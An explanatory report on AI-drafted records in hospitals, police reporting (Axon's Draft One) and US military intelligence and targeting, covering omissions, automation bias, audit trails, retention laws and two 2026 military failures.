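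Some summaries omit information because the model never received it. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected physicians' comments on 147 summaries from a tool by Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations five times. The tool used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only 8,192 tokens, and one physician complained that it had summarised just two notes. Newer models can read far more, but code should still list any notes the model didn't receive.

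### How well clinicians check drafts

All these systems rely on a clinician to correct the draft. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (2026), an analysis of official guidance on AI tools that write clinical notes, found that this check is the main safeguard. For example, Manitoba's medical regulator requires doctors to "verify and validate" generated content before it enters a patient's record.

Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output and disregard information that contradicts it, makes the check less reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust the system. Of the other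 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. They could all see the image, so the drop can't be due to missing information.

The effect may be weaker for text drafts than for mammogram ratings. Rating a mammogram takes judgement, and a confident suggestion can sway a judgement more easily than it can mislead a nurse who looks up a potassium value. The planted errors were also more frequent than a hospital would tolerate in a real product. But a fluent paragraph may be more convincing than a one-word rating.

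Reviewers can be very good at catching obvious errors. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The person who dictated a note knows what it should contain, and a misheard word often produces nonsense. A note that leaves out an allergy still reads normally, and *For the record* says that omissions may be particularly hard to find for this reason.

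*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested editing under time pressure at NYU Langone Health. Ten junior doctors had ten minutes to read a patient's record, then three minutes to edit each of two summaries, one by a physician and one by a model, without knowing which was which. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physician's. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions and rated the model's more complete, by 3 points on a ten-point scale, but found more fabrications in it, by about 1 point.

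So some invented content survived the editing, although the editors had just read the record. They didn't know the source of the text, so trust in a machine can't explain why they edited the model's text less. It may have needed less work, or it may have read so smoothly that they missed its errors.

The better completeness score conflicts with the UCSF and Dutch results. The NYU team spent weeks defining a good summary before writing the model's prompt because they "couldn't find a consensus definition" in the literature, William Small told Becker's Hospital Review in *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. That preparation may have reduced omissions. The lack of a consensus definition also suggests that what counts as an omission depends partly on who is judging.

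In the UCSF study, the model's narratives had 1.75 omissions on average and the doctors' had 0.86. A reviewer would therefore have to find (1.75 − 0.86) / 1.75, or 51%, of the model's omissions just to match what doctors achieved without a draft. For GPT-5.1 in the poisoning study, the figure is 53%. None of these studies measured what share of omissions reviewers find, so a hospital that relies on review should measure it. It could delete known facts, such as an allergy or a pending result, from test drafts and count how many its staff put back. Police forces whose officers sign off drafts could run the same test.

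The result would probably depend on how well the reviewer knows the patient. April Liang, a physician who took part in the Stanford research, found the drafts most helpful for complicated patients she had met shortly before discharge. One draft highlighted a patient's anaemia, which was not the reason for the stay but was something the family doctor needed to know. Physicians who have just met a patient gain the most from such a draft, but they are also the least likely to notice omissions.

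### The notes that busy people write

A model's draft should be compared with ordinary notes rather than perfect ones. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* describes more than 15 years of research in which ordinary discharge reports were often late, incomplete or without a workable plan for the patient. In a survey that the UCSF researchers cite, 44% of hospital physicians said they were too busy to prepare good discharge summaries.

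The doctors in the UCSF study wrote their narratives on normal working days, so their average of 1.82 errors per narrative already includes the effects of tiredness and interruptions. Some of their 0.31 fabrications per narrative may be details the doctor remembered from a conversation that nobody wrote down, which a reviewer who has only the notes will count as fabrications. *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?* found that most of the content of discharge summaries came from outside the records of the stay, including from the physician's memory. That memory probably also helps doctors omit less, and even a better model would have no access to it.

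People also make the kinds of errors they look for in models. A physician in San Diego reported that Epic's tool had described a narrowed heart valve as "moderate" when the cardiologist's note called it "severe". Kahl and colleagues reverse the two words when they discuss this case, saying that the tool replaced "moderate" with "severe".

On current evidence, a physician with enough time writes a more complete note than a model does, but such a physician is not always available. Emergency department staff often hand patients over verbally, with no written note, so a model's imperfect draft may be an improvement if somebody checks it. Hospitals need randomised trials to find out whether patients do better with these drafts. NYU Langone is planning one to measure its tool's effect on note quality and charting time, and Veeva's trial listings include another with an estimated 786 patients.

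### One handover note, item by item

In this invented example, a 78-year-old woman is in hospital with heart failure, and the evening nurse hands over at 20:00.

| Item | Content | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | Penicillin (rash) | Code, from the allergy list |
| Furosemide, which removes excess fluid | 40 mg into a vein, last dose 18:00 | Code, from the record of doses given |
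| Digoxin, which slows the heart | 125 micrograms by mouth, last dose 08:00 | Code, from the record of doses given |
| Potassium | 3.1 mmol/L at 15:40, down 0.7 since yesterday | Code, from the laboratory system |
| Next blood test | 22:00 | Code, from the list of orders |
| Daughter's remark | "She fell at home last month. Gets up in the dark and won't call anyone." | Code, word for word from the nurse's note |
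| What matters tonight | Get the 22:00 potassium result and call the doctor if it is still low. Offer help to the toilet during the night. | The evening nurse, perhaps with a model's suggestions |

A model can't improve the first five items, and an error in any of them could be dangerous. If it wrote 400 mg instead of 40 mg, or left out an allergy, a busy reader might not notice. Code copies these values exactly, but it must copy the right ones. For doses, the program should read the record of doses given, because patients don't always take what was prescribed. As with an empty shift log, an empty allergy list should appear as "no allergies recorded", not "no known allergies".

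Code could also have prevented part of the omission in the Stanford antibiotics case. A program could have counted the nine days of intravenous treatment from the record of doses given and printed that number beside the new drug. It could also have printed the reason for the new drug, if the prescriber had entered one.

The last row depends on connecting the others. Furosemide lowers potassium, and low potassium makes digoxin more likely to disturb the heart's rhythm, so the 22:00 result is urgent. Because this combination is well known, a hospital can write a rule that flags it every time. The second instruction is there because furosemide makes people pass more urine, and this patient gets up in the dark, doesn't call anyone and has recently fallen. That combination is harder to foresee, so a hospital is unlikely to have a rule for it. A model could well make the connection, but on another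 night it might list it after six less important ones.

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes hospitals in Taiwan that already divide the work in roughly this way. Their older handover form filled in the patient's details automatically. In the new version, a model also drafts the sections nurses used to write, including the recommendations, and a nurse revises and confirms them.

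For the recommendations, it may be better for the nurse to write what matters tonight first, and for a model to then list anything in the record that seems important and is missing from the note. Automation bias would have less influence because the nurse would not start from the model's priorities. The model would also point out things the nurse had missed, which users of both BT-Nurse and the Stanford drafts valued. If the model left out the daughter's remark, the nurse's note would be no worse than before.

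## Police reports: tracing who wrote what

A police officer may have to defend a report's wording in court months after writing it, whereas a nurse can correct a handover note the next day. Prosecutors use police reports to decide on charges, and both sides use them to negotiate guilty pleas. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) points out that nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from such pleas. The report is therefore often the main account of what happened, and it isn't tested at trial.

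Hundreds of US police departments use Draft One, a program in which a language model writes the first draft of an officer's report. Its maker, Axon, is also the country's largest supplier of body cameras. Many departments welcome the help. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* notes that many officers spend hours a day on reports and that many departments have unfilled positions.

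### From body camera to signature

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes these steps:

1. The body camera uploads its audio, and speech recognition software turns it into a transcript.
2. The officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest. The officer also chooses a length, from about 200 words to 600–800.
3. The officer can add details by speaking or typing.
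4. A language model writes the report. By default it uses the first person, as if the officer had written it.
5. The officer edits the draft, then types their name under a statement that it matches their recollection and that they are willing to testify to its accuracy.

The model works from a transcript of the speech, not the video, so if a man silently raises his fist, the transcript contains nothing about it. The model can mark missing information with a bracketed "INSERT", and the software rejects the report until the officer has dealt with every one. But the model can only do this if something in the conversation suggests that information is missing.

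Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see and to repeat what people tell them. This gives the model more information, but it also puts the officer's interpretation into the transcript. If an officer says "you're getting aggressive" to someone who is only upset, the model has to treat that as the officer's opinion and not as a fact.

Axon's default settings block drafts for felonies and for any incident with an arrest, though a department can allow both. Departments can also turn on two checks meant to make officers read the draft. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim that a spy network consisted of trained squirrels, which the officer has to delete. This catches officers who don't read the draft, but not those who read it without comparing it with what happened.

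The other check requires the officer to change 10–40% of the words. Moving words counts as a change, so if the threshold is 10%, an officer with a 400-word draft could meet it by moving one 40-word paragraph and leave a false sentence untouched. An officer with an accurate draft would have to make pointless changes.

### What the log left out

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation of Axon's Draft One. It had obtained records from dozens of police agencies and compared them with Axon's manuals. The audit log showed when an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings, but it contained none of the text. In departments that pasted the text into another company's records system, the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window.

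An Axon product manager said in a recorded discussion that the company chose not to keep the drafts because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. The manager added that customers need not worry about extra copies. Axon's guide gives a similar reason, that reports should not exist outside a department's own records system. This is a reasonable concern about sensitive data, but a department could have stored the draft in that same system.

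Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every version they type. EFF objected that one person writes every version in a word processor, whereas Axon's software writes the first version in Draft One. EFF is right about the first draft, but the comparison is fairer for the officer's later revisions.

Some departments could not establish which reports had started as AI drafts. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a sentence in each report disclosing the use of AI, so staff searched for "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. The police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled with a similar request until Axon, which was keeping track internally, exported the list for them.

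Axon's software lets officers delete automatic headers and footers, so a search for a sentence in them misses any report from which an officer has deleted it. It would be more reliable for code to set a field in the report's database record whenever someone uses a draft. The officer couldn't edit that field, and a department could list the reports that used drafts with one query.

Axon has since improved the product. Its *AI Era Plan Q3 2025 Update* (2025) announced usage reports that departments can run themselves, showing how many drafts each officer generates and submits or copies. The company then scheduled a December 2025 release for an option to keep original drafts, because new laws required it. According to the March 2026 guide, the option is off by default and only available in the United States. It saves the text from before the officer began editing, but not the edited versions.

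One of its settings deletes a draft when the department deletes the recording behind it. If a department keeps recordings for two years and reports for ten, it would lose the draft eight years before the report. Axon's guide advises such departments to leave the setting off.

### What a first draft can settle in court

EFF worries most about an officer whose testimony contradicts the report. The officer could blame the model for the contradictory sentence, and without the model's draft nobody could disprove the claim. An honest officer would also need the draft to prove that the model had introduced a mistake.

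In this invented example, an officer visits a Ms Cole after a neighbour reports shouting. The signed report includes four statements:

| Signed report | Recording | First draft | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ms Cole said her brother left at 9 pm." | She says so | Same sentence | The model, from her words |
| "She had a fresh cut on her left hand." | Nobody mentions it | A gap for injuries | The officer |
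| "The kitchen smelled of alcohol." | Nobody mentions it | Same sentence | The officer's notes or the model's invention |
| "Her brother had threatened her before." | She says he never has | Same sentence | The model, and the officer missed it |

Without the first draft, nobody can tell whether the officer or the model supplied the cut and the smell of alcohol, or which of them got the threat wrong. The draft shows the source of the cut and of the error about the threat, but not of the smell. The officer may have noticed the smell and typed it into the box for additional details. Draft One records that the officer added something but doesn't save the text, so a defence lawyer could call a true observation a fabrication.

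The recording usually still exists, so a lawyer who listens to it can discover that the threat is false, whoever wrote the sentence. The officer who signed the report is responsible for it in any case. But the recording can't show what the kitchen smelled like, and a lawyer negotiating a plea may not have time to listen to all of it.

Even with a complete set of drafts, a reader can't fully separate the officer's memory from the model's wording. An officer may leave a sentence unchanged because they remember the event, or because automation bias leads them to accept wording that sounds right. Reading the draft may also change what they remember. The American Civil Liberties Union considers this contamination impossible to solve, even in theory.

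That is too pessimistic, because officers could record their own account in the existing box for additional details before reading a draft. If Axon stored that account, a court could compare it with the report, much as a nurse's own priorities can be compared with a model's suggestions.

### Disclosure and retention laws

California has the strictest of the rules that EFF describes. Its SB 524 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to AW Attorneys' *SB 524*, and covers AI that writes a narrative from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. A report written with such a tool must name the program and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true.

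The police must also keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report. They need an audit trail that identifies, among other things, who used the AI, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill. A California State Senate press release adds that the trail must identify the recordings used for the report. A draft does not count as the officer's statement, which is sensible because the officer may have rejected every word of it.

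The original bill went further than the final law, which requires departments to keep only the first draft (ETO AGORA). The police lobbying group PORAC objected in a statement to KVPR (2025) that the original bill would have made departments keep every draft and interim version, burdening short-staffed forces and creating broad liability. *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*, a summary by the law firm LCW, describes the final law as covering all drafts. A department that follows this summary will keep a better record than the law requires.

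"First draft" is also ambiguous, because an officer can shorten or lengthen a draft, add details, or discard it and generate another. If the first version leaves out a threat and the third includes one, a court would want to see both and to know what the officer changed in between.

Utah's SB 180 requires a police report that contains AI-generated text to carry a disclaimer, and the officer must certify that they have checked the report for accuracy. The law lacks California's rule on drafts, so readers can tell that a report contains AI-generated text but not which sentences the model wrote.

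The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses any police narrative produced with the help of AI. In its memo, the office cites "legitimate concerns about some of the products on the market now" but expects that AI reports may become reliable in the near future. EFF still cited the refusal in its December 2025 review. A ban avoids the problem of attribution only if officers obey it, and the prosecutor still needs usage logs to find out whether they do.

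Other prosecutors are still working out their positions. Grigg's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (2026) reports that the prosecutor's office for Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies in November 2026 about disclosing AI in written narratives. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) says a small but growing number of Michigan police departments use AI tools to write reports. Fradella and White add that in a pilot at one of them, Warren, officers had to write as little as 10% of some narratives themselves.

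### Does it save time?

The best evidence on speed is a controlled study from 2024 by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues, covering 85 officers and 755 reports in Manchester, New Hampshire. Only some of the officers could use Draft One. The researchers compared the times at which officers started and filed their reports, and found that Draft One made no difference to how long reports took.

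Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier*, which quotes a Forbes investigation from July 2026, explains that officers spent the time they saved removing irrelevant details, correcting mistakes and adding important facts missing from the draft. Most of them still thought Draft One was faster, just as Stanford's physicians overestimated how much time their drafts saved. Sutton mentions a companion paper on these impressions, *Writing at the speed of hype*.

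Manchester stopped using Draft One in 2024. Anchorage, Alaska, did too, after a three-month trial in which reviewing the drafts took up much of the time saved by generating them, EFF reports.

Axon advertises that Draft One saves officers up to 15 hours a week. The officers in Manchester spent nearly an hour on each report. If Draft One halved that time, as Axon has claimed, an officer would have to write about 30 reports a week to save 15 hours. Writing that many without it would take most of the working week. A sergeant in Heber City, Utah, estimates that it saves six to eight hours. That estimate may be right, since results vary between and within departments, but the officers in Manchester also believed they were saving time.

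Drafts from newer language models probably need fewer corrections than those from 2024 models. But a better model still can't add facts that nobody said aloud, so the officer has to supply them before or after the draft. Checking a draft against the recording also takes as long as it did before. Departments need a new trial with current software, and it should measure the errors left in signed reports as well as the time officers spend on them.

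### Errors that look plausible

In October 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on a test of Draft One with an old case. According to Fradella and White, the draft included a claim that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the recording the woman had said there were no threats. The reviewing officer noticed the discrepancy. However, an earlier threat sounds likely in such a case, so a hurried officer could easily have left the claim in, and it could have affected the charges.

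The best-known error is much less dangerous, because nobody would file charges based on it. In Heber City, *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background, and the report claimed that an officer had turned into a frog. If the film had been a crime drama, the officer might have had more trouble spotting the mistake.

Both cases started from words on a recording. The transcript can also be wrong before the model receives it. ACLU (2024) cites research showing that speech recognition works much worse for African American Vernacular English. It also quotes customer reports that Draft One does worse with long interviews, pursuits, traffic accidents and noisy places.

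If the software transcribes "I never hit him" as "I hit him", a faithful summary of the transcript will contain a false confession. Comparing the report with the transcript would not reveal the error, so someone has to listen to the recording. EFF raises a subtler case, in which a person says "yeah" to show that they are listening and the model treats it as agreement.

These examples don't show how often errors survive review. Press attention has grown along with the number of users, but newspapers choose the most striking errors. The Independent called the reports a growing concern in a post on 2 December 2026, which qcp shared in *AI Police Reports Are a Growing Concern*. To calculate a rate, somebody would have to compare a random sample of signed reports with their recordings. Comparing the first drafts too would show how many of the model's errors the officers had caught.

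Later readers may also miss errors in a polished draft. Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy* (2026) quotes the ACLU's concern that AI-assisted reports could seem better than an officer's own work because they contain more detail and sound authoritative. A lawyer would have no more reason to doubt the false sentence about Ms Cole's brother than the true one about 9 pm.

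### Names, addresses and number plates

Axon's Form One does a narrower task than Draft One: it puts details such as names and addresses into the right boxes on police forms. Police in Lafayette tested it for seven months, and many officers found that it wasted time. In emails that Forbes obtained and Techdirt quotes, they complained that it got names and number plates wrong even when someone had said them clearly. One officer wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds by hand now took three minutes.

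Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product, so the final version may be better. But a form that takes 30 seconds to fill in leaves little time to save. Even if Form One filled in every box instantly, the officer would still need to check the answers, which could easily take 20 seconds.

Names and licence plates are unusually hard to recognise from speech. In an ordinary sentence, the other words help software guess a word it has misheard, but nothing in a plate such as "7MBD410" indicates whether the third letter was a B, a D or a P. Techdirt argues that if Axon's software can't get names right, there is little reason to trust it with a whole narrative. That doesn't quite follow, because a narrative can be mostly right even if the names in it are wrong, though it can go wrong in other ways.

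Direct lookup suits these fields much better. The police already hold records of many people and vehicles, and Axon itself sells a phone app that can look up a name in a department's records. The app can also scan the barcode on a US or Canadian driving licence, which contains the details as structured data.

| Field | Source for code to copy | What the officer still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's name and date of birth | Barcode on the licence | Whether the licence belongs to the driver |
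| Address | The same barcode, or police records | Whether the driver still lives there |
| Owner of a car | Vehicle register, using the number plate | Whether the registered make and colour match the car |
| Witness without identification | Matching names in police records | Which of several people with that name it is |

A lookup can also expose a mistake. If an officer standing beside a red Honda enters one wrong letter of the plate and the register returns a blue Ford, the officer will notice. A model that transcribes the same letter incorrectly produces only a plausible plate number, with no vehicle description to check against the car.

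Database lookup can also cause errors, since a wrong match could attach a stranger's criminal record to a witness in every report that copies the match. When the software finds two people with the same name, it should therefore let the officer choose between them. A model could still help with a question whose answer is not in any database, such as which of three people in a recording was driving. The software could then show the model's answer as a suggestion, next to the names it has copied from the licences.

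### What an adequate record contains

To trace who wrote what in a model-written report, a department needs more than the first draft. The table compares a full record with what Draft One stored, according to the March 2026 guide.

| Part | What to keep | What Draft One kept |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The recording, the transcript as the model received it, the officer's notes and any form fields the model used | The recordings' ID numbers and the incident details, but not the officer's notes |
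| Model | Its version, settings and instructions | The guide lists no model version among the log entries |
| Drafts | Every draft the officer generated, including discarded ones | The original draft, if the department has switched this on |
| Edits | What changed between the draft and the signed report, and who changed it | No edited versions |
| Signature | Name, time, the statement the officer signed and a hash of the final text | The officer's name and the text of the statement |

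The form fields became more important in 2026. According to the May 2026 edition of Axon's *Draft One User Guide*, drafts in Axon's own records systems also use whatever the officer has already entered elsewhere in the report. If the officer picks the wrong name from a list, the model will repeat it in the narrative. An investigator needs to know what the field contained when the model wrote the draft, because someone may have corrected the field since.

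A department needs to know which version of the model wrote each draft to find related errors. If it discovers that one version often turned "no threats" into "threats", it could use the version number in each record to list every report that might contain the same mistake and tell the prosecutor. It still needs the saved draft, since rerunning the same version may not reproduce it.

Code can work out most of the edits by comparing the saved draft with the signed report, so nobody has to store every keystroke. Axon is already developing software that will make this comparison to learn each department's preferred style, according to its *Detailed Description of Use Case*. The software will keep only patterns that occur in more than 60% of the pairs, partly to protect personal details, and will delete the pairs within six hours. An auditor would want the rare changes that this filter removes,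 such as a change from "threatened" to "did not threaten".

Axon's software can't track changes made after an officer pastes the draft into another company's records system. That system would have to log them and store the original draft's number. A hash of the signed text would link the signature to one exact version. If a supervisor later changed a sentence, the hash would no longer match and the system could ask for a new signature.

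Officers should also have to sign whenever they use any part of the draft. Draft One lets them copy pieces of up to 250 characters, up to half the draft in total, before they have to sign. From a draft of 2,500 characters, an officer could copy five 250-character pieces, perhaps 200 words, without signing Axon's statement. The log would show that the officer had requested a draft, but not that any of it went into the report.

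PORAC's concern about the burden is weak on storage. An 800-word draft takes up about five kilobytes, so a department with 10,000 reports a year and five drafts of each would need about 250 megabytes a year, far less than it needs for video. The concern about liability is more serious, because a defence lawyer could ask about every saved draft. But if an officer generated three drafts and only the last one contained a threat, the lawyer ought to be able to ask why.

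Even a complete record only shows how a sentence got into the report. An independent reviewer has to compare the sentence with the recording to check whether it is true, and a department should have this done for a random sample of signed reports. If 5% of signed reports contain a serious error, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them (0.95^20). With a sample of 60, the chance falls to about 5%.

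## Two US military reports: an invented cargo and an unread warning

Armed forces can act on an intelligence report within hours, long before anyone could challenge it in court. In 2026, US military reporting failed in two opposite ways. In one case, a chatbot supplied a false claim about a ship's cargo. In the other, a database returned an outdated entry exactly as stored, while a correction was in a separate system. As of late September, the US government had not published a full account of either failure, so most of what is known comes from journalists and their unnamed sources.

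### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the first story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military made plans to intercept the ship.

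CNN spoke to four people familiar with the episode. According to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third person said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that an analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

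Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that the analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, the list of goods on board. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) from government databases and reached the false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

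One source called the report "entirely false", which fits what the officials found. The same source said it "almost started a war", but that is one person's guess about how China would have reacted. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so it is unclear whether the chatbot made up an item or gave a sinister meaning to a real one, such as a pump that both factories and enrichment plants use. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Its use of classified databases suggests a government system, but a former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

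### How the claim lost its source

Each step made it harder for the next reader to see where the claim came from:

| Step | What the next reader got | What was harder to see |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot combined several sources | A conclusion about the cargo | Which source, if any, supported it |
| The analyst accepted the conclusion | An analyst's finding | That a chatbot had reached it |
| AI put the finding into the standard format | An ordinary-looking intelligence report | That the finding had started as an answer to a question |
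| The military circulated the report | A reason to board the ship | That nobody had checked the claim properly |

The first step mattered most. If the chatbot listed its sources, the analyst either didn't open them or didn't notice that they failed to support the conclusion. If it listed none, the analyst had nothing to check and should not have passed the claim on as a finding. Checking is harder when the chatbot combines sources, because a conclusion drawn from a manifest and an intercepted message may appear in neither, and a reader has to open both and judge whether it follows.

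The news coverage of this episode shows that people lose track of sources too. Ynet credits all four of CNN's sources with the details about the boarding party and the aircraft, although CNN had two sources for each detail. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, whereas CNN says officials did. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, while Ynet describes that command only as the origin of the information. These differences appeared within about a day. Readers can resolve them because CNN's original wording still exists and the other outlets name CNN as their source.

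### Why the format was convincing

Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the report's familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

That was a fairly reasonable response, because a standard format is informative as long as it takes work to produce. An analyst who fills in a report by hand must state the claim precisely and, if the form requires a source, find one. Some weak claims fail at this stage, so the format is evidence that a claim has passed it, even though the layout itself proves nothing.

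Suppose analysts have 100 findings, of which 80 are sound and 20 are not. Writing them up by hand exposes most of the unsound ones, so 72 sound findings and two unsound ones become standard reports. A commander can then expect a report to be sound 97% of the time (72 out of 74). If AI formats all 100 findings, the reports look the same, but only 80% are sound. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones. But any tool that makes the format effortless will have a similar effect unless another check replaces the one that writing by hand provided.

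Formatting the report with code would not have solved the problem by itself. If the analyst had typed "nuclear weapons components" into a template, the report would have looked just as official. A template helps only if it also checks what is entered, for example by requiring a document number beside every factual statement and leaving out any statement without one. The analyst could still cite a document that doesn't support the claim, but an officer could open that document before sending aircraft.

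### What code could have reported

In this invented example, one line of a ship's manifest lists 40 vacuum pumps for a food-packaging company. Vacuum pumps have many ordinary uses, and some types are also useful for enriching uranium. The same line could lead to three different reports:

| Method | Text in the report |
|---|---|
| Code copies the line | "Declared cargo, line 12: 40 vacuum pumps. Recipient: food-packaging company." |
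| Code also compares it with a list of sensitive goods | "Line 12 may match a controlled item. The manifest gives no model number." |
| A language model interprets it | "The ship is carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme." |

The first program prints only what the manifest contains, so it cannot add cargo that isn't listed. The second could produce a false alarm if its list were too broad, or if a careless programmer had it print "nuclear components" for every match. But an officer who doubted the result could find the rule and the manifest line behind it. The model's sentence states a possibility as fact and omits the pumps, the only detail an expert could have assessed.

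Smugglers lie on manifests, and a program that copies "food-packaging equipment" from a manifest will do so even if the crates contain something else. The report should therefore describe the cargo as "declared", and analysts need other evidence to find out whether the declaration is true. A model can help with this. For example, it might match the recipient to a different name in an intercepted message, which no rule would have caught. It should present the match as a question for the analyst, with links to the message and the manifest line. Reading both takes a few minutes, far less than preparing to board a foreign ship.

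### A school in a list of military sites

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Estimates of the death toll range from 150 to about 180. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun.

The building had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the building from the compound had appeared between 2013 and 2016. By the time of the strike, the school had its own website and was active on social media.

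The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that gives the best account of the records. In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site and flagged them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop its targets, so the warning never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry, which still described a military site.

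That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing problems. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

Like the pump station's program, a query to this database would have given the same wrong answer every time without any malfunction. The entry had probably been right once, but nobody updated it when the building changed.

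Printing the date of the evidence behind each entry's category, such as the latest image that someone examined to decide the category, would be more useful than printing the date of the last review. The review date could have made matters worse, because if reviews of the building had updated it, the entry would have looked recent although its content was old.

Even that date might not have been enough. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the military used seven-year-old images, which would date them to around 2019. Bloomberg later reported that a satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right, the school may have been visible in the images the military had. Newer images would have helped, but someone also had to check them to see whether the building was still military.

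### What part AI played

Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System. This Palantir software shows satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen and helps staff choose targets and weapons. Maven also used Anthropic's language model Claude, though reports differ on how. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Livingstone adds that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

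No published evidence shows that a language model classified the school as a military site. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that former officials blamed the strike on people who had kept outdated information in the data that Maven used. It adds that reviewers who had only this information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

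In September, Bloomberg published a longer investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation, but its headline overstates the findings. The officials described three failures that compounded one another: outdated intelligence, deep cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike.

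US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners prepare many targets in advance and work in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long they spent on each one. But Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut the time needed to build and check target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't do so for Minab.

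Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The new function shows that software could plausibly do the check that some staff had expected, but it does not prove that the earlier version was defective, because a company may add a safeguard it never promised.

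The accounts from March and September are compatible. People left the old entry in place, and a faster process then gave other people less chance to notice it. This resembles the automation bias found among radiologists, except that the radiologists accepted a wrong suggestion, while some of the Central Command staff seem to have taken the absence of a warning as reassurance. Maven's screen should therefore distinguish "checked, no conflict found" from "not checked".

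No published account establishes that Claude drafted a legal justification for this strike. If it did, the draft would have relied on the same outdated database entry. A commander might then have seen an entry, a ranking and a legal justification that all agreed, but the ranking and the justification would both have come from the entry, so the three would have amounted to one piece of evidence.

Livingstone also quotes Pentagon data in which Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are worrying for other uses of the system, but they have little bearing on Minab because they measure how well software recognises objects in images, and the reporting on Minab points to an error in a stored record.

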